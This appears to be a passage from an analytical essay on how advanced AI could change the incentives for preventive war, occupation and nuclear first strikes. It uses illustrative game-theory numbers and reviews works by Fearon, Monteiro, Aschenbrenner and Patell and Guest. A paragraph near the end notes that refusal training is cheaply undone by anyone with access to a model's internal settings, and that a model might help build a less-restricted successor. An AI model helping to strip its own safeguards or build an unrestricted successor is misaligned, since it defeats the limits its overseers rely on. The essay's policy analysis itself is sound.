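Leaders may misuse the intelligence they receive. Schub, in *Are You Certain?*, argues that well-founded certainty favours peace, but that leaders and their advisers often treat information as more precise than it is, which can make war more likely. He thinks this error is most common when the people who run a country's diplomacy do not help make the estimates, and when leaders have no combat experience. A computer-generated percentage could encourage the same error by making a guess look like a measurement. Leaders can also reject intelligence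 they dislike, as Trump did over Iran in 2025.

Even accurate software will raise many false alarms if secret programmes are rare. Suppose two out of a hundred states are secretly arming, and the software catches 90 per cent of such programmes but also flags 5 per cent of innocent states. It would flag about seven states, about five of them innocent.

### Cheaper force

The best evidence that AI makes fighting easier comes from Iran, where Maven made American air strikes much faster. The war was still expensive for the United States and the world economy.

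A state would risk very little by attempting some preventive attacks. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, lists cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination among the ways to set back a rival's AI project. A defender can usually discourage an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, but this works only if the attacker would lose something by failing. If the attacker would lose almost nothing, even a small chance of success may be enough reason to try. Threats of retaliation would also do little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden. Mueller adds that attacks small enough to hide may not achieve much.

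In open warfare, a state that alone had AGI might be able to disable an enemy's communications and sensors while keeping intruders out of its own. Fearon thinks this could greatly help an attacker, at least for a time, though he is unsure whether it is realistic. If both sides had similar abilities, neither could be sure its own systems would work when needed, and any complicated operation would become riskier. He guesses that AGI would then favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground in view of the other side's sensors and weapons.

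If so, the leading state would enjoy its largest advantage before others caught up, which would give it a preventive motive.

### Detection and cost in the 2014 example

The example based on Debs and Monteiro's model shows how better detection and smaller losses from using force work against each other. As before, the target loses 1 by arming, gains 10 from arming if it is not attacked, and loses 10 if it is attacked. The dominant state loses 100 if the target completes its weapons. Suppose also that the dominant state gains 12 from removing the target's government, whether or not the target is armed.

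| Cost of war to the dominant state | It detects 20 per cent of secret arming | It detects 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | The target arms, and there is no war | The target arms, and there is no war |
| 20 | War about 84 per cent of the time, usually against an unarmed target | The target does not arm, and there is no war |
| 5 | War, whether or not the target arms | War, whether or not the target arms |

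When war costs 120, its net cost is 120 − 12 = 108. This is more than the weapons would cost the dominant state, so it does not attack even with proof that the target is arming. Suppose AI cuts the cost of war to 20 but does not improve detection. The net cost falls to 8, so, as before, the dominant state attacks on slight suspicion and is usually mistaken.

If AI also raises detection to 50 per cent, the target expects to do worse by arming than by staying unarmed. The dominant state knows this and leaves the target alone. AI-assisted concealment would push detection back to 20 per cent and restore the danger of war.

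Better detection no longer helps prevent war once war costs less than 12. At a cost of 5, the dominant state gains 7 by invading a country it knows is harmless, but only because it wants the government gone. A state that cared only about the weapons would stay at peace at 50 per cent detection, even at that cost. The same AI could therefore make a state safer to live with if it pursues defensive dominance and more dangerous if it pursues offensive dominance.

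These numbers are invented, and the dominant state in the example knows in advance what a war will cost. The Bush administration greatly underestimated the cost of the Iraq War. A government that overestimates what AI can do may act as if it were in the bottom row of the table when it is in the middle one.

### Would occupation become easier?

Most of the deaths and spending in the Iraq War came after the invasion. About 97 per cent of American deaths came after Bush announced the end of major combat. Cheaper bombing would have reduced these losses only slightly, but cheaper policing and administration might have reduced them a great deal.

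Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described what such policing might look like in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He imagined millions of robotic police officers, surveillance of the whole population, and AI systems that would use nearly perfect lie detection to check every citizen for disloyalty. He was warning about dictators controlling their own people, but an occupying power could use the same machines. They would not desert, as Iraq's police did in 2003, and the occupation would not require American soldiers to serve fifteen-month tours.

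More modest tools might also help. Iraq's occupiers had trouble keeping track of public employees, paying dismissed soldiers and guarding weapons sites, and software could do part of that work. It could also translate for troops who did not speak Arabic.

Fearon gives reasons to doubt that AGI could run a society well. It may quickly solve a well-defined problem such as designing a vaccine, but governing requires large numbers of people to change what they do each day, and they have conflicting preferences and private information they may not want to reveal. Some questions, such as who should get what share of public spending, have no technically correct answer. Iraq's occupiers faced that sort of question when Shia, Sunni and Kurdish parties disputed who would control the state.

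Surveillance might keep a new leader's people from rebelling, but it would not remove the conflict Downes found between what they want and what his foreign sponsor wants. A ruler who depended on foreign machines would look even more like a puppet, and one who gained control of them could ignore his sponsor. AI could make occupation cheaper without producing the friendly and stable government that was the reason for the war.

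The wars of 2026 do not test any of this, because the United States occupied neither Iran nor Venezuela. The argument that AI would make occupation easier is the most speculative of the three, but it matters most to whether another war like the one in Iraq would turn out differently.

### The comparison with the Gulf War

Aschenbrenner expected AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He thought superintelligence could compress a century of military research into less than a decade. He illustrated the military advantage of such a lead with the 1991 Gulf War, in which he judged the American-led coalition to be 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in technology.

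Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. By his account, the coalition barely matched Iraq in troops, tanks and artillery, but it had guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. It won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 troops and more than 3,000 tanks.

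The comparison shows what better technology can do to an army in open desert, but it leaves out the more than five weeks of bombing before the ground war. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. The 1991 victory left Saddam in power. When the United States used a similar lead to remove him in 2003, it won almost as quickly and then fought in Iraq for years.

Aschenbrenner thought the lead would work even against nuclear powers. In his scenario, better sensors find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories build thousands of interceptors for every missile that remains. He wrote that a lead of only months might be enough if AI improved fast.

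Aschenbrenner wanted democracies to use their lead in AI to enforce safety rules on the rest of the world. His precedent was the nuclear non-proliferation system, which he said ultimately rested on American military power. This argument is close to the case for invading Iraq, which Washington presented as enforcing disarmament. A state that commits to keeping superintelligence out of dangerous hands must decide what to do when a government refuses to let inspectors into a suspected data centre. Aschenbrenner saw the danger of so much power, and thought anyone who held it would struggle to resist the "terrible temptation" to use it.

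### Preventing a monopoly or preserving one

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether expectations like these could lead to war. Their framework, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, has four variables: the kind of power shift a state expects, how well preventive action would work, what losses it would bring, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. They think the danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will be fast, and that the first state's lead will last.

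Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that preventive war is unlikely. But they think a state is more likely to start such a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. That would make the leading state the more likely attacker.

Fearon's 1995 model suggests why. Suppose again that two states dispute a prize of $100 a year, worth $1,000 in total today. One expects its rival to get AGI first. It still has an even chance of winning a war now, but the war would cost it $500 because the rival is so strong, so fighting is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $500 = $0. It does better to keep its share of this year's $100, even if the rival will later take everything.

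Now suppose that only the rival has AGI. It has a 95 per cent chance of winning, and war would cost it only $50, so fighting is worth $900. If it lets the other state catch up, the odds next year will be even and war will be worth $450. Waiting is then worth at most $100 + 0.9 × $450 = $505, which is less than $900, so the rival attacks.

Different assumptions would change both results. A state that feared destruction by its rival, not just poverty, would have more reason to fight before the rival got AGI. A state with a monopoly could not expect to defeat a nuclear-armed opponent for $50.

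Some strategists have proposed that states prevent a monopoly by threatening to sabotage any AI project that comes close to one. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, gives several reasons to doubt the threat. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. No level of progress would clearly call for an attack, and intelligence on a rival's progress would hardly be good enough to justify a war. The United States invaded Iraq on poor intelligence, but Iraq could not retaliate as China could.

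*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is less reassuring. In its simplest model, the American and Chinese economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Adding powerful new weapons or the possibility of a first strike makes the rivalry more unstable. Shared dangers, such as terrorists acquiring AI, could give both countries a reason to cooperate on limiting access to it.

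### States with nuclear weapons and states without them

Fearon argues that AGI would not overcome nuclear deterrence. Nuclear weapons protect weak states because a government can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and 2 per cent of China's, but its weapons make an invasion too dangerous for either. The United States has thousands more warheads and a vastly larger economy, but it has not been able to depose the Kim family or stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

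He compares conventional conflicts between major states to wrestling matches, which size and skill can decide. Conflicts between nuclear states are more like auctions in which the bids are risks of nuclear war. A ruler fighting for his own survival will accept more risk than a foreign government that wants him gone, so the strongest state cannot count on winning.

AGI would change this only if it gave a state a disarming first strike or an almost perfect defence. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at nearly the same moment. Thousands of machines and people would have to perform as planned in an operation that nobody could rehearse in full, so no one could confidently calculate the odds of success.

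An invented example shows how hard it is to destroy an enemy's whole arsenal. If the enemy has 200 weapons and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 13 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent each, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one survives.

The defender would also respond. Fearon suggests that it could add decoys, disconnect its control systems from outside networks, or hide weapons at sea or inside the attacker's territory. A missile shield would not stop a bomb already smuggled in. Fears about American missile defence have apparently already led Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range.

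All of this takes time, and small arsenals are in more danger than large ones. If each weapon has a 99 per cent chance of being destroyed, the chance of destroying them all rises to 82 per cent when there are 20 instead of 200. A leader might be tempted to strike before the other side had adapted. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely even then, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

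Mueller argues that what leaders expect of AGI matters more for deterrence than what it can do. A government that wrongly believed its nuclear weapons were about to become useless could attack while they still worked. Opinions differ widely on whether that fear is reasonable. Delaney thinks that if only one country developed superintelligence, it would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to get the outcomes it wants against all others and to stay ahead. A reader who had studied the question replied that the chance was below 10 per cent.

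Fearon's reassurance applies only to states with nuclear weapons. He expects AGI to help armies take territory from states without them, as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. In Monteiro's terms, AGI would leave the major powers roughly as safe as before and make the minor powers more vulnerable. The leading state would gain little freedom to attack China or Russia, but it could gain a great deal of freedom to attack countries like Iraq in 2003 or Iran in 2026.

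Those countries would then have a stronger reason to seek nuclear weapons, and the leading state would have a stronger reason to stop them. Fearon thinks AGI could also spread at least radiological and perhaps nuclear capabilities, and he worries most about individuals and small groups getting biological and chemical weapons. A government that feared such weapons would face the argument of 2002 again, with even less chance of detecting the danger in advance, because a biological laboratory needs no enrichment plant or reactor.

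### Where Monteiro's theory stops

A disarming first strike against every other nuclear power would leave no state able to deter the leading state, so Monteiro's category of major powers would be empty. His theory is about a world in which other states still have considerable freedom of action. He writes that it "would no longer apply" if the strongest state gained control over all the others, which he calls hegemony.

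The ability to win any war might not be enough to reach that point. In 2011 Monteiro listed America's advantages, including a chance of destroying Russia's nuclear forces in a first strike, and still described the world as unipolar. The United States had the only nuclear weapons for almost all of the period from 1945 to 1949, but he did not count those years as unipolar because the Soviet Union was stronger on land in Europe and Asia.

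A state would also have to use its military lead to make other countries obey it, which the United States failed to do in Iraq. A dominant state with AI-run surveillance and an unbeatable army might do better, but it would still have to know what it wanted from nearly two hundred governments and notice when they evaded its demands.

Monteiro does not try to explain how a state might become a hegemon, or whether it would then fight more or less often. War might become rare because open resistance would be hopeless. The hegemon might also use force constantly against rebels and disobedient officials, in operations that would not count as wars between states. The years after 1990 are a poor guide to such a world, because nuclear weapons protected several countries from attack.

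### Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

A state approaching such a lead would have good reason to promise not to abuse it, since frightened rivals might attack before it gained that lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could make that promise believable. Their concern is what they call trampling, using an AI-enabled advantage to threaten another country's survival.

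They identify two obstacles. The first is the power shift itself. A promise made today has to hold in a future where the United States is far stronger, and penalties that seem severe now may seem trivial by then. If AI made the economy ten times larger, a $1 trillion fine would hurt about as much as a $100 billion fine does today. The second is that intentions can change along with power. New leaders take office, and the same leaders may want more once they can get it. An adversary could believe that an American president was sincere and still fear what that president or a successor would do with overwhelming power. The bargain with Gaddafi broke down even without a power shift on that scale.

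Public promises are the simplest remedy. A government that breaks one may lose the trust of its voters and of other states. But American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gains from it, and foreign governments would have few ways left to punish the United States. Cebul and his co-authors found in their survey experiment that a record of restraint makes promises more credible. On 28 February 2026, five days after Patell and Guest published their paper, the United States attacked Iran during a period of negotiations.

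Large sacrifices work no better as signals of restraint if the state bears them whatever it does later. Suppose that avoiding a preventive attack is worth 20 to a restrained state. An aggressive state also hopes to gain 100 by exploiting its lead, so avoiding an attack is worth 120 to it. The aggressive state would make any sacrifice that the restrained state would make, and only the aggressive state would make one greater than 20. Patell and Guest conclude that such sunk costs are poorly suited to showing restraint.

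A better design makes the state lose something only if it breaks its word. The United States could place money or other assets with a third party, which would keep them if it attacked. Patell and Guest see three difficulties with this escrow:

- **Timing.** If the assets come back on a fixed date, an aggressive government can wait for them and then attack. One solution is to keep AI chips permanently in another country and let Americans use them remotely.
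- **Size.** A deposit large enough to outweigh the gains from trampling may be too large for any American government to accept.
- **Theft.** A state strong enough to trample its rivals may be strong enough to take its deposit back, although it would have to seize the assets before their holder could destroy them.

Developers could also build restraint into the AI. They already write model specifications, documents that describe how a system should behave, and could include a requirement to respect other countries' sovereignty. If a system reliably refused to help with an attack, its owner could not use it for one. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with access to a model's internal settings can cheaply undo such training. An adversary would have to verify that the known systems were safe and that no secret ones existed. Even a model that refused to design weapons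 could make scientific discoveries that people turned into weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits.

Other measures would make it harder for a president to act alone. Patell and Guest discuss appointing officials with a record of restraint, reducing the secrecy around AI-derived weapons, and giving Congress more say over the use of force. Existing proposals might not cover the wars that concern Patell and Guest. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI-run first strike might do neither. Congress is also an uncertain safeguard if it shares the president's fears, as it did when it authorised the Iraq War by large majorities.

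Patell and Guest's more speculative remedies include weapons that can fire only in response to aggression, an idea the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 1987. Nuclear weapons already have electronic locks against unauthorised use, but these restrain individuals, not the government. A defensive lock would need a definition of aggression that a machine could apply. Governments disagreed about that definition in 2002 and again in 2026, when the United States described its attack on Iran as preemptive. Another proposed mechanism would destroy or lock important American assets if it detected an American first strike. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits today.

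Even a believable promise might protect less than it seems to. Trampling, as the paper defines it, threatens a country's survival, and Iraq survived the 2003 invasion as a country. A leading state could keep a promise not to destroy other countries and still overthrow their governments. A promise to respect sovereignty would go further, but the UN Charter already contained one in 2003 and did not prevent the invasion.

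Patell and Guest are more hopeful about less extreme cases, where an adversary may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would want to use it. Several modest measures together might then make waiting seem safer than attacking. They might also only need to work until the adversary caught up.

Another approach relies less on trust. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. A country that could survive coming second would have less reason to start a preventive war. China could probably afford a similar policy, but most states without nuclear weapons could not.
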